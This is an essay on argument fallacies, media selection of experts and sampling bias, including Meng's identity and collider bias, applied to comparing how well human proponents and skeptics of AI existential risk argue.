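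Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, identified another form of the straw man, which doesn't require distorting an opponent's argument. The critic selects a relatively weak opponent, and so misrepresents how strong the opposition is in general or how the debate stands. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) calls this the selection form and contrasts it with the familiar representation form.

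The selection form is also known as the weak man. Aikin and Casey divide it into three steps. The critic picks the weakest argument that the other side actually makes, defeats it, and draws or implies a larger conclusion about the other side. In their example, Serenity favors eating local food because it does not depend on petroleum-intensive fertilizers, does not travel across the country, and sustains local farming. Archer replies that the fuel savings from shorter journeys are tiny and declares the whole movement ludicrous. He may be right about the fuel, but he has not addressed the other two reasons.

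*The Weak Man Fallacy*, a blog post about American politics, quotes Talisse and Yvonne Raley on why a weak man is harder to detect than a straw man. A listener can sometimes recognize the truth behind a distorted claim, but to notice a weak man, the listener has to know about the better arguments the speaker left out. Ines has this difficulty with her television pundit. She can check that people quote him accurately, but she can't learn from the quotation whether other skeptics argue better.

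A critic who uses a hollow man invents a silly position and attributes it to a vaguely defined opponent, often with the words "some say". Aikin and Casey's example is a 2012 newspaper column in which Peggy Noonan wrote out the supposed thoughts of "some left-wing men" without naming any. This is the easiest of the three errors to check for when someone describes an AI camp, because a reader can ask for a name.

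None of these moves is always a fallacy. Aikin and Casey imagine a conversation in which Angelina mentions a particularly bad argument against gay marriage, from a blogger who thought gay marriage would allow him to marry his box turtle, without suggesting that it is the best her opponents can do. On their account, the moves become fallacious when someone uses them to end a discussion too early and to cast unfair doubt on an opponent's competence. An outsider comparing camps is trying to decide whose competence to trust, so a weak man can do more damage in that comparison than in an argument about the position itself.

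People can also choose weak opponents without meaning any harm. Aikin and Casey report that philosophy teachers do so for historical interest, ease of teaching, and availability. Someone writing about AI could easily choose exemplars for the same reasons. Well-known figures have a place in the history of the dispute, their views are easy to summarize, and recordings of them are easy to find.

### When a bad argument is the common one

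In a March 2015 post on Econlib, Caplan asks when it is fair to criticize a viewpoint for a "painfully foolish" position. He distinguishes four cases, in which none, some, many or most of the viewpoint's adherents hold the position. If none do, the critic has built a straw man. In the other three cases, the criticism is unfair only if the critic overstates how common the position is among adherents.

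Caplan also says that criticizing a person for a foolish view is fair if they hold it and a straw man if they don't. A critic who blames a viewpoint's leaders or best adherents for a foolish belief of the rank and file is attacking a straw man only if those leaders or adherents reject it. Caplan thinks leaders seldom do, because few people become leaders by explaining what their own side gets wrong. He thinks critics misrepresent the best adherents much more often, because finding them takes effort and it is easier to assume they are scarcely better than everyone else.

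On Caplan's view, settling an accusation of straw-manning requires finding out how many people hold the criticized position, however foolish it is. The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues gives a rough idea for AI. Assuming one argument per conclusion, the most common optimistic story about existential risk accounted for only about 11% of the optimistic conclusions, and the most common pessimistic story for only about 13% of the pessimistic ones. A critic who found a serious flaw in either story could say that some podcast speakers relied on it, but not that most did.

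Readers of Caplan's post raised two good objections. Eric Rall pointed out that a critic can exaggerate without making any false claim. If someone keeps answering conspicuously bad arguments and never mentions better ones, a casual reader may assume none exist. Caplan's test should therefore apply to what a critic implies as well as what they state. Lliam argued that a philosophy isn't debunked even if most of its adherents hold a foolish view, since most adherents of any philosophy believe some stupid things. This objection need not defeat Caplan's rule, which can be read as a rule about how to describe adherents, not about how to tell whether their position is false.

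In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Weak Man Argument* (2009), Sanchez (2009) defends answering a weak argument when it is the prevalent one. The best arguments for Christianity may be those of Aquinas or Augustine, but he doubts that many people believe because they read *On Christian Doctrine*. He expects the prevalent argument to be weaker than the best one often, because simple arguments are easier for many people to learn. He writes that a three-sentence argument is unlikely to be very good but is "a lot more likely to spread".

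Maloney sets two conditions, which *'Weak Man' Arguments* endorses. The weak argument must be widely believed or distributed, and the critic must acknowledge that defeating it does not settle the larger question. Under these conditions, Sanchez's defense is sound, and it justifies studying typical members and their usual arguments. It also gives Ines a reason to expect typical members of both camps to argue worse than the best ones. If she finds that the average proponent relies on a slogan, she learns little about how the camps differ until she also looks at the average skeptic.

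*The Weak Man Fallacy* adds that bad arguments deserve an answer when they have enough support to influence policy, but says critics sometimes answer them to discredit more reasonable people. In its example, many liberals treated conspiracy theorists in the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, as the movement's core. A few years earlier, they had objected when commentators used September 11 conspiracy theorists to discredit opposition to President Bush. A reader who thinks a particular proponent or skeptic discredits the other side could ask whether they would accept a similar person as representative of their own.

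### The iron man

A critic can also be too generous. Aikin and Casey use the term "iron man" for replacing someone's poor argument with a better one. This is often good to do. For example, when a student makes a clumsy objection to the political philosopher John Rawls, a teacher can show the student how to improve by restating the objection as a more interesting one.

It can also mislead an audience. In a television interview in January 2012, Lesley Stahl asked the Republican politician Eric Cantor how his party's opposition to raising taxes fitted with Ronald Reagan's having raised them. Cantor falsely denied that Reagan had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that tax rates were much lower at the end of Reagan's presidency than at the start. That claim is easier to defend, but it does not answer Stahl's question, and it made her look careless with facts although she had been right.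 Aikin and Casey conclude that someone who makes an iron man of one speaker can make a straw man of the speaker's critic.

They give three other signs that improving an argument is a mistake: the argument clearly has little chance of being relevant or successful, the work would take time that more important issues need, or a reply may encourage the speaker to produce more bad arguments. In *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (2016), they use the iron man to clarify the limits of open-mindedness as a virtue.

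The same thing could easily happen in the AI dispute. Suppose a proponent says on television that every intelligent being wants power, and a critic replies that plenty of intelligent people do not. A sympathetic viewer explains that the proponent meant that power is useful for many different goals. That is a better argument, but the proponent did not make it, and the critic now seems to have missed the point. A viewer sympathetic to a skeptic could likewise turn the remark that language models only predict the next word into a careful claim about the limits of current training methods. When admirers do this for a leader, people sometimes call it "sanewashing".

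Whether Ines should improve an argument depends on what she wants to know. To find out whether the position is defensible, she should test the strongest version she can find, whoever thought of it. But when she grades the proponent's conduct, she has to grade what the proponent said. Otherwise she could credit all 100 members of the imaginary camp with the lecturer's answers, and the member who answered nothing would score ten.

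## Why prominent voices differ from the rest of a camp

Ines chose the three people in each camp whose names she had seen most often. Reporters, publicists, hosts and the speakers themselves all influence which names she sees, so her sample is not random. Some of the qualities that make a person well known, such as how readily they admit doubt, are also ones she wants to grade.

### How a name becomes familiar

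Brennen, Schulz and colleagues interviewed 17 technology journalists and five AI researchers in the UK for *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019). Journalists short of time go back to people who have already given them quick, interesting quotes, because a new source takes effort to find and may say nothing usable. One journalist admitted that reporters, particularly in broadcasting, find someone with "a plausible manner" and stick with that person too long.

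Early exposure leads to more exposure. Some of the journalists reused quotes from other outlets' articles or from press releases, so a researcher who appears in one article may turn up in several more without giving another interview. Five articles quoting the same person may therefore count for no more than one, as with the followers of Goldman's guru, though Ines might take them as five editors' separate judgments that the person is worth hearing.

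Employers also help some people become prominent. Large technology companies have publicity departments that many university press offices can't compete with. One journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some journalists strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly.

Several reporters at tabloids and online outlets also had traffic targets, which pushed them toward topics that reliably attract readers. Social media platforms that rank posts by engagement probably have a similar effect, and they also affect how people write. Someone who notices that their blunt posts spread more than their careful ones has a reason to be blunter.

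Broadcasters and debate organizers want contrast. A host gets a livelier program by inviting one guest who expects extinction and one who finds the idea absurd than by inviting two who put the risk at 3% and 8%. Both camps get equal time, but if most of their members are closer to the middle, the audience sees an unusual member of each.

### News mentions up to 2019

Brennen and colleagues also measured how unevenly the news media distribute attention. They searched Google Scholar for people with academic email addresses who listed AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks as a specialty, and took the 150 most cited in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US. They counted how often each name appeared alongside AI-related keywords in 34 British and 80 American news outlets between September 1980 and September 2019. They excluded Alan Turing, who had hundreds of mentions but died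 in 1954. They also dropped one British scholar for lack of reliable data, which left 149 in the British group.

| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most mentioned scholars: share of mentions | 76.9% | 70.0% |
| Ten most cited scholars: share of mentions | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Scholars with no mentions at all | 92 of 149 | 84 of 150 |
| Scholars with an industry affiliation | 20 | 29 |
| Their share of mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
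| Their share of citations | 15.0% | 19.3% |

Across the two countries, the 16% of scholars with a paid job at a for-profit company received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the citations. Just 12 people had more than 30 mentions each. Nine had strong ties to industry, and two were philosophers.

A statistical model that controlled for career length, gender and discipline found no significant relationship between citations and mentions. The British result narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06, against 0.05), so citations may still make a difference. Industry affiliation was the strongest predictor, and the model estimated that it multiplied a scholar's mentions by about 35 in the UK and 21 in the US. These figures are very uncertain. The published standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 11 to 108 for the UK and 9 to 48 for the US. Before these adjustments, the average industry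 scholar had about 8 times as many mentions as the average other scholar in the UK, and about 11 times as many in the US.

Brennen and colleagues point out that companies have been hiring prominent researchers. Some of these people may therefore have been famous before they took an industry job, so the job does not necessarily cause the attention they get.

The result about citations is also narrower than it sounds. Everyone on the list was among the most cited people in the field, so the study cannot show that reporters ignore expertise. It suggests that among leading researchers, having even more citations did little to attract reporters. (Climate contrarians are another group whose media visibility is out of line with their scientific standing.)

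For Ines, the biggest limitation is that only people with an academic email address could get onto the list. Most forum theorists work outside universities and don't have one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had one on his Google Scholar profile, so he could count as an academic. The counts also stop three years before the release of ChatGPT, and they don't measure what anyone thought of AI risk or how well they argued for their views.

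### Who gets quoted now

More recent evidence also shows that reporters rely heavily on industry. Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Tech Policy Press, 2024) analyzed a sample of *New York Times* articles about AI from January to March 2024. The commercial technology industry employed 67% of the people quoted and 61% of the people mentioned, while 3.5% of those mentioned came from civil society organizations. The sample covers one newspaper over three months, and Barakat does not give the number of articles. Many stories about AI are also about companies, and a reporter covering a product launch has good reason to quote the people launching it.

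Barakat also looked at how the newspaper described its sources. People quoted on what a technology could do were usually industry insiders, and several articles called them "AI experts", while a Berkeley professor was called an "outside expert". The articles typically presented people from outside the industry as skeptics or contrarians, whatever they had said. These labels could mislead Ines before she picks anyone. A professor who fears a catastrophe and criticizes an AI company might come across as a skeptic in the newspaper, although Ines's definition would count that professor as a proponent.

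Opinion pages can feature different people than news stories do. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, collected 74 opinion pieces about AI from leading Swedish newspapers, the latest from October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and people from non-governmental organizations 10. The other four came from a combination of companies and academia. Sweden may differ from the United States, but the type of article probably matters too, because people who write opinion pieces usually put themselves forward, while reporters decide whom to call.

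Even articles about AI's harms often appear in the business press. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) studied which AI risks news outlets cover in different countries. Its sample includes 7,983 American articles about negative impacts of AI, 24% of them from *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider*. If reporters at these publications call the executives they already know, readers who follow AI risk there will hear from many executives.

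It is harder to say whether news coverage favors proponents or skeptics. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews research that mostly predates the generative AI boom. In a 2018 study of British coverage, nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. Researchers in Canada found very few critical voices in the established media, and a review of 30 studies found largely positive coverage. However, Nielsen also cites the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented journalism that gives prominence to claims about extinction.

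Relying on industry sources does not clearly help either camp, because both have had members in industry, such as Sam Altman among the proponents and Yann LeCun among the skeptics. But it changes which members of each camp the public hears. Company heads become overrepresented among proponents and lab insiders among skeptics, while ethics scholars at civil society organizations seldom appear. If Ines takes her names from the news, she may compare two groups of technology executives.

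### Fame and forecasting

An unbalanced mix of strata can mislead if famous people argue differently from everyone else. The best-known evidence that they do comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran a series of forecasting tournaments between 1984 and 2003. In these, 284 experts, including professors, journalists and government officials, made 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, Tetlock's summary of the results for the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance, and that those with the biggest news media profiles tended to do worse than their less famous colleagues. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, a *New Yorker* review of Tetlock's book about the project, quotes his finding that "experts in demand" were also more overconfident than less prominent colleagues.

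Tetlock explains the difference by dividing experts into hedgehogs, who apply one grand theory to everything, and foxes, who draw on many ideas, concede points to their opponents, and often use words like "however". In *The problem with punditry*, he reports that hedgehogs make more mistakes but get more hits on Google. He asks readers to imagine a media executive who must attract more viewers to keep their job. One expert weighs the arguments and concludes that things will probably stay much as they are, while the other grips viewers with talk of radicals seizing power and oil prices soaring. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says that experts who want a lot of media attention should not be diffident.

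Both optimistic and pessimistic experts overestimated how likely their scenarios were. Between 1985 and 2005, the "boomsters" gave their rosy ten-year scenarios a probability of 65%, but only 15% of them came true. The "doomsters" gave their bleak ones 70%, and only 12% came true. If a skeptic cites the doomsters' record against people who warn about AI, others can cite the boomsters' record against accelerationists.

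The link between style and fame was weak, however. Tetlock (2006), in *Expert political judgment*, reports a correlation of 0.28 between how balanced an expert's thinking was and how little media attention the expert received. Balanced thinking therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in media attention, so many famous experts could still be careful thinkers. The correlation between balanced thinking and avoiding overconfidence was somewhat higher, at 0.37. Tetlock adds that causation surely runs both ways, since overconfident people may be more quotable and also seek more attention.

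These tournaments did not test AI commentators, so applying the results to Yudkowsky or LeCun is an extrapolation. Television producers probably have much the same preferences whatever the topic. But foxes may have succeeded partly because political situations usually continue, which makes "more of the same" a good forecast. That forecast could be wrong more often in a field that changes as fast as AI.

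Accuracy also differs from epistemic conduct. Overconfidence and unwillingness to concede a point are closer to what Ines wants to grade. Tetlock objects to people using his work to dismiss experts altogether, and says in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret* that those who cited his book as a reason not to listen to experts on Brexit had misread it in a "somewhat dangerous" way.

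### Why audiences fail to correct for selection

A reader who knows that famous people are unusual could allow for it. A 1980 experiment by Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett suggests that people often fail to do so, even when told that an example is unusual. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, participants learned about a woman on welfare who was suffering hardship. The experimenters told some participants that she was typical of people on welfare, told others that she was atypical, and told a control group nothing about whether she was typical.

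Richard Nisbett later summarized the result with a colleague in *Perception of Social Distributions* (Nisbett and Kunda, 1985). They wrote that people may draw essentially the same conclusions about a population whether they are told that an extreme-looking case came from the middle of it or that the case is a highly biased sample. If the same is true of AI commentators, captioning a television guest's views as unusual among skeptics would do little to stop viewers from judging skeptics by that guest.

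Nisbett and Kunda cite an earlier experiment in which people remembered individuals with extreme characteristics more easily, and so overestimated how many there were. They also note that people with extreme opinions are likely to make sure that others notice them.

Their own results are more encouraging. They asked 98 students at the University of Michigan to estimate how 100 of their fellow students would answer questions about their attitudes or behavior, and compared the estimates with real answers from other students. The estimated averages correlated with the true ones at 0.73 for attitudes and 0.42 for behavior. For behavior, a typical student's estimate was about as accurate as the average of two random students' answers.

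These students were estimating the habits of people they lived among. Ines has met few AI researchers, if any, and most of what she knows about them comes from the media. She might learn more from a few randomly chosen members of each camp than from years of reading the news.

Whether people generalize from a single case also depends on how uniform they think the group is. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues, 1983), 46 students imagined exploring an unfamiliar island. Some heard about one example of each thing they found, others about three or 20. After hearing that one sample of a rare element burned with a green flame, students most often estimated that 100% of the element on the island would do the same. They were more cautious about generalizing from an obese man to the rest of his tribe, even after hearing of 20 obese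 men.

Generalizing from one member to a whole group is sensible as long as people are right about which groups are uniform. They tend to see groups they don't belong to as more uniform than their own. In a 1980 experiment by Quattrone and Jones, students watched someone from their own university or another one make a choice, then estimated how many others at that university would make the same choice. They generalized more readily when the person came from the other university. A proponent who sees one skeptic dodge a question may therefore conclude that skeptics dodge questions, but treat a fellow proponent who dodges one as an exception.

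People tend to see other groups as more uniform than their own, a finding that Guinote (2002) calls consistent but not universal. Researchers who pooled many studies of this effect found that it was small, and stronger for real, lasting groups than for groups created in a laboratory. Members of small minorities tended to show the opposite pattern and saw their own group as more uniform. AI camps are real groups, so the effect may be fairly strong, but a skeptic at a conference full of proponents might not show it.

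Small samples, as well as prejudice, can make the members of another camp seem all alike. Most people know fewer members of other groups than of their own, so they often see less of how much those groups vary. Suppose half of each camp answers objections well and half answers them badly. If a proponent has heard only three skeptics, picked at random, there is a one in four chance that all three behave alike. If she has heard ten proponents, the chance that all ten behave alike is about one in 500. She could reason well from what she has seen and still conclude that skeptics are all the same.

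Nisbett and colleagues found that people are more likely to apply statistical principles to everyday problems after training in statistics, and also when they can see how a sample arose. A writer who explains that she chose the three skeptics a certain newspaper quoted most often might therefore help her readers more than one who only warns that the three are unusual.

### The case for famous exemplars

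One defense of Ines's choice is that people often become prominent because they have achieved something. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has a Nobel Prize, and reporters don't decide who wins one. Brennen and colleagues' data support this argument a little. Each extra year of research activity was associated with 7% to 8% more news mentions, which roughly doubles the number over ten years. Longer careers usually contain more achievements, although they also give reporters more time to mention someone. If companies hired researchers who were already eminent, the attention to industry scientists also partly reflects that eminence.

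But scientific achievement does not guarantee good judgment in public debates. Collins notes in *Expert Political Judgment* that neither years of experience nor working within one's specialty distinguished the better forecasters in Tetlock's study.

Some people are famous because they were right about something important when others were wrong. In WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*, Tetlock says hedgehogs would be overrepresented among the experts who made the most far-sighted predictions of the previous 50 years, even though their average record is worse than foxes'. A person who made such a prediction about AI deserves a hearing. But a camp may contain many people whose equally bold predictions were wrong, and Ines is unlikely to have heard of them.

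The other argument for famous exemplars is that they have more critics, so they may learn to be careful. Tetlock has some evidence for this too. From 2011 to 2015, he helped lead a team in a much larger forecasting tournament launched by an American intelligence research agency. In his University of Pennsylvania summary, he suggests that public accountability improved the forecasts, and that even opinionated hedgehogs became more cautious when they knew their accuracy would soon be compared with their rivals'. He also warns that some kinds of accountability make people more rigid and defensive.

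Unlike the tournament, television programs rarely score predictions, and Tetlock complains that pundits who overclaim seldom face consequences. Scrutiny is therefore more likely to improve what famous people say about next year's AI systems than what they say about extinction, because nobody can check claims about extinction in time to damage their reputations.

Scrutiny can also make famous people look worse than they are. Suppose a well-known proponent makes 500 public statements and gets 2% of them badly wrong, while an obscure one makes 20 and gets 10% badly wrong. The famous one has made ten serious errors, which critics have probably collected, and the obscure one has made two that perhaps nobody noticed. If Ines counts the errors she can find, the famous proponent will seem much more careless, though his error rate is only a fifth as high. A fair comparison would require her to check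 a similar sample of statements from each.

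## How large the error can be

Even if famous people argue worse than the rest of their camp, the effect on Ines's comparison could be small. The size of the effect depends on how strongly fame correlates with conduct, how few people she picks, and how much conduct varies within each camp. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula that combines these three factors. All the camps, grades and correlations in the examples below are invented.

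### Meng's identity

For any sample from a finite population,

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the camp that Ines samples, and σ is the standard deviation of the members' grades, which measures how widely the grades vary. ρ is the correlation between the members' grades and a number that is 1 for each member Ines picked and 0 for everyone else in the camp. If ρ is negative, she has tended to pick people who behave worse than average, and her sample mean is too low.

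The error in the sample mean equals the covariance between selection and grade, divided by f. That covariance is the correlation between the two multiplied by their standard deviations, which are √(f(1 − f)) for selection, recorded as ones and zeros, and σ for grade. Dividing √(f(1 − f)) by f gives √((1 − f)/f), so the error is the correlation times σ times √((1 − f)/f).

The formula is easy to check on a camp of four members with grades of 2, 4, 6 and 8. If Ines picks the two lowest, her sample mean is 3 and the true mean is 5, so the error is −2. Since f is a half, the middle term is 1. The correlation is −0.894 and σ is 2.236, so the formula also gives −2.

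The middle term grows quickly as the sampled share shrinks. It is 1 when Ines samples half of a camp but almost 10 when she samples 1% of it, so a correlation that looks negligible can produce a large error. Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election, when Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely than other voters to report their preference in a large online survey, with ρ at about −0.005. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would estimate his support no better than a random sample of about 400.

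Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, found an even larger loss. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2021, its estimate of how many American adults had received a vaccine was no more accurate than one from a random sample of 10 people.

### Does the size of a camp matter?

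Two imaginary camps have the same average conduct, but one has 500 members and the other has 5,000. Ines picks five exemplars from each, and ρ is −0.05 in both. In the smaller camp f is 1%, so her sample mean is too low by 0.05 × √99, or about 0.50σ. In the larger camp f is 0.1%, so her sample mean is too low by 0.05 × √999, or about 1.58σ. The larger camp therefore seems to behave worse by about 1.1σ, although the two behave equally well. In the earlier imaginary camp of 100 people, σ was about 1.8 points, so this gap would amount to about two objections out of ten.

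Meng calls the general pattern the Law of Large Populations. If ρ stays the same, the ratio of the actual error to the error expected from a random sample grows with the square root of the population's size.

But there is little reason to think ρ would be the same in both camps. Even if Ines chose members at random, ρ would typically have a size of about 1/√(N − 1), where N is the number of members. That is 0.045 in the smaller camp and 0.014 in the larger. A correlation of −0.05 is therefore close to the typical chance result in the smaller camp, but three and a half times the typical chance result in the larger one. Using the same correlation for both camps amounts to assuming that selection is much more biased in the larger camp.

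Sometimes the two camps cannot have the same ρ. If Ines gives each person only a pass or a fail, and half of each camp would pass, the worst she can do is pick five people who fail from each camp. ρ is then about −0.10 in the camp of 500 but only −0.03 in the camp of 5,000, so a ρ of −0.05 is impossible in the larger camp.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, make this criticism more broadly, pointing out that ρ depends on how a trait is distributed in the population as well as on how people enter the sample. In their model, half the population is four times as likely as the other half to answer a survey, and twice as likely to be vaccinated. As more people get vaccinated, ρ rises, even though nobody's chance of answering has changed. Two camps could likewise have different ρ because their members' grades are distributed differently, even if fame worked the same way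 in both.

### Picking the most prominent

A more realistic model uses Ines's actual rule of picking the best-known names. Suppose she picks a camp's five most prominent members, and let r be the correlation between prominence and grade across the whole camp. If both traits are normally distributed and linearly related, the expected shortfall is the absolute value of r times the five members' average prominence, with both shortfall and prominence measured in standard deviations.

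Animal breeders use the same calculation to predict how much better than average their chosen parents will be. They call the selected group's average, measured in standard deviations above the population mean, the selection intensity (Groen Kennisnet, *Selected proportion and selection intensity*). The top 1% of a population averages 2.665 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 0.1% averages 3.367 (table in Groen Kennisnet, *Appendix*).

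With r at −0.3 in both camps, the five most prominent people fall short by about 0.8σ in the camp of 500 and 1.0σ in the camp of 5,000. The false gap is now only 0.2σ. A third camp of 50,000 makes the difference between the two models clearer:

| Members (invented) | Shortfall if ρ = −0.05 | Shortfall if r = −0.3 | Shortfall if Ines picks the five worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50σ | 0.80σ | 2.67σ |
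| 5,000 | 1.58σ | 1.01σ | 3.37σ |
| 50,000 | 5.00σ | 1.19σ | 3.96σ |

A ρ of −0.05 is impossible in the largest camp, because the five exemplars would have to be worse than its five worst members. If r is held constant instead of ρ, making a camp ten times larger adds only about 0.2σ to the shortfall. Camp size therefore matters little if Ines picks by prominence and prominence is equally correlated with conduct in both camps.

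A difference in r between the camps matters far more. If both camps have 500 members but r is −0.5 in one and −0.1 in the other, the shortfalls are about 1.33σ and 0.27σ. This creates a false gap of about 1.1σ between camps with the same average conduct. Such a difference in r could arise if one camp's best-known members became known through combative talk shows and the other's through scientific journals. With five people from each camp, the gap in a single comparison would typically differ from 1.1σ by about 0.6σ due to chance.

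If the two camps have equal shortfalls, the comparison comes out right on average even though both grades are too low. Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped run the Facebook survey, defend it partly on the grounds that it was meant to track changes and compare places, which a steady bias does not spoil. The results give them some support. In May 2021 the survey overstated vaccination by 17 percentage points, yet Bradley and colleagues found that its ranking of the states agreed fairly well with official figures, with a rank correlation of 0.78. In March, when the states had similar vaccination rates, the correlation was only 0.31. Ines also wants a ranking, and it would be harder to get right if the camps were close together.

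The normal distribution is assumed here for convenience. News mentions are extremely uneven, as the counts of AI scholars showed, but Ines's rule uses only the order of the names, so she could convert the ranks to a normal scale before calculating r. Assuming a straight line is riskier, because her five exemplars are at its extreme end, and the most famous people in a camp might behave much better or worse than the trend among ordinary members suggests.

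### When attention goes to the wrong strata

Judging a camp by its famous members can mislead even if the famous members of each stratum behave exactly like the rest. In this invented example, the skeptics have four strata, labeled with letters instead of names because the grades are not estimates of any real group's conduct.

| Stratum (invented) | Share of skeptics | Mean grade | Share of media attention |
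|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 7 | 10% |
| B | 35% | 6 | 20% |
| C | 15% | 3 | 45% |
| D | 10% | 5 | 25% |

Weighting the grades by each stratum's share of the camp gives skeptics a true average of 5.85. The proponents' average, which Ines knows exactly, is 5.5, so skeptics behave slightly better on average.

If Ines picks one typical person from each stratum and averages their grades, skeptics get 5.25 and fall behind proponents. C and D make up half of her sample but only a quarter of the camp. If she picks skeptics in proportion to the media attention they receive, their average drops to 4.5, and proponents lead by a full point. Compared with the true shares, weighting by media attention shifts 45 percentage points of weight from the two best-behaved strata to the two worst.

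Weighting by stratum would fix this example, but it corrects only the mix of strata. Meng extends his identity to this case by applying it within each stratum and adding up the errors, each multiplied by the stratum's weight. If the skeptic Ines picks from each stratum scores half a point below that stratum's average, the skeptics' correctly weighted score is 5.35, which is still behind the proponents'. The skeptics would come out ahead if the proponents' exemplars also fell half a point short, since that would lower the proponents' score to 5.0.

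The true difference in this example is only 0.35 points, so it is easy to reverse. If the skeptics had really led by two points, they would have stayed ahead even under the media's weights.

### Two ways to become famous

Choosing exemplars by fame can also distort how traits seem to be related. Another invented camp has 1,000 members. One hundred have outstanding credentials, 100 are very combative, and ten are both. So 10% of members with outstanding credentials are very combative, as are 10% of those without. Having either trait makes a member famous, and nothing else does.

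| Invented camp of 1,000 | Combative | Not combative |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding credentials | 10 | 90 |
| No outstanding credentials | 90 | 810 (not famous) |

Ines hears only from the 190 famous members. Among them, 10% of those with outstanding credentials are combative, compared with all of those without. The correlation between outstanding credentials and combativeness is −0.9 in this group, although it is zero in the camp as a whole. Ines can't see that the traits are unrelated because the other 810 members never appear in the news.

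Statisticians call this collider bias. *Covariates* gives an example about Hollywood, where talent and beauty are unrelated in general but either helps an actor succeed. If a successful actor has no talent, we can therefore infer that the actor is beautiful. Statistical Rethinking's *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror* uses the same effect to explain why newsworthy scientific studies can seem less trustworthy. If reviewers care about both newsworthiness and trustworthiness, a study that is weak on one must be strong on the other to be accepted, so the two will look negatively correlated among accepted studies.

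In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) warn that researchers often expect an unrepresentative sample to distort averages but not associations. The camp's experts are exactly as combative as its other members, but Ines could make this mistake and conclude that the experts are unusually calm, or that a lack of expertise made the combative members that way.

Her estimate of the average would be wrong too, since 53% of the famous members are combative, compared with 10% of the camp. In this example she could correct that by looking only at famous people with outstanding credentials, because every member with such credentials is famous. That would not work if, for example, fame required a high total of credentials and combativeness. The less eminent experts would then need to be combative to become famous, so famous experts would be more combative than experts as a whole.

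People may also become famous for different reasons in different camps. If a second camp has the same mix of members but its experts get attention only when they are combative, it has 100 famous members, all combative. Ines would see one camp where about half the people are combative and another where everyone is, although the two camps' members are equally combative overall.

### The missing measurements

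Nobody has measured ρ, r or σ for proponents or skeptics of AI risk, or the average grade of any stratum. These examples show that selection could produce a gap as large as the ones people notice between the camps, but not that it has. The direction of the error is also uncertain. If scrutiny makes famous people more careful, r could be positive, and prominent exemplars would make their camp look better than it is.

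Ines can't find ρ by studying her exemplars more closely, because her sample contains no unselected people to compare them with. Both Meng and *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) point out this limitation. Bradley and colleagues could calculate ρ for vaccination only because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had counted the doses, and no agency counts how often AI commentators answer objections.

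Meng's identity also assumes that the recorded values are correct, and Ines's grades may not be. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine a perfectly random sample in which an intimidating interviewer gets everyone to say they are vaccinated, so the estimate is badly wrong even though the selection was fair. If Ines grades skeptics more harshly because she disagrees with them, she could find a large gap between the camps even if she sampled both perfectly. Errors in selection and grading can also cancel out, so an accurate result would not prove that either was sound.

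When ρ is unknown, Meng suggests taking a plausible value from a similar study and checking how much the answer changes. The closest available figure for r may be Tetlock's correlation of 0.28 between balanced thinking and a lack of media attention. If it applied to conduct in an AI camp of 500, the five most prominent members would average about 0.75σ below the camp's mean. But that correlation comes from political forecasters, and a single figure can't show whether r differs between proponents and skeptics.

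She can still calculate how large the difference in r would have to be to explain the whole gap she observes. If she compares the five most prominent people from each of two camps of 500, she divides the gap, in standard deviations, by 2.665. A gap of 1σ could come entirely from a difference in r of about 0.38, such as −0.4 in one camp and −0.02 in the other. A gap of 0.5σ could come from a difference of about 0.19.

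## Two attempts to compare camps in climate science

Nobody has measured how fame relates to conduct among AI commentators, but two teams have compared whole camps in the climate dispute, person by person. Both teams wrote down how they chose people, so readers can see how the selection rules affected the results. The studies are relevant here only for their methods, not as evidence of whether proponents or skeptics of AI risk resemble either side of the climate dispute.

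### Sorting researchers by what they signed

Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010), in *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, divided 1,372 researchers into two groups. The convinced accepted that human greenhouse gas emissions had caused much of the warming of the previous half century. They had signed one of four statements calling for action, or had contributed to the physical science volume of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The unconvinced had signed public statements expressing some form of doubt. Prall's *Cato09 authors table* lists such statements, including a 2009 newspaper advertisement with 115 signers by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

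The team measured expertise by the number of climate publications and left out everyone with fewer than 20, which reduced the list to 908 researchers. They measured "prominence" by citations, so it means standing among scientists, not the kind of fame that brings names to Ines's attention. The unconvinced researchers had substantially less expertise and prominence by these measures. About 97% of the leading researchers were convinced, and only one of the fifty with the most climate publications was unconvinced.

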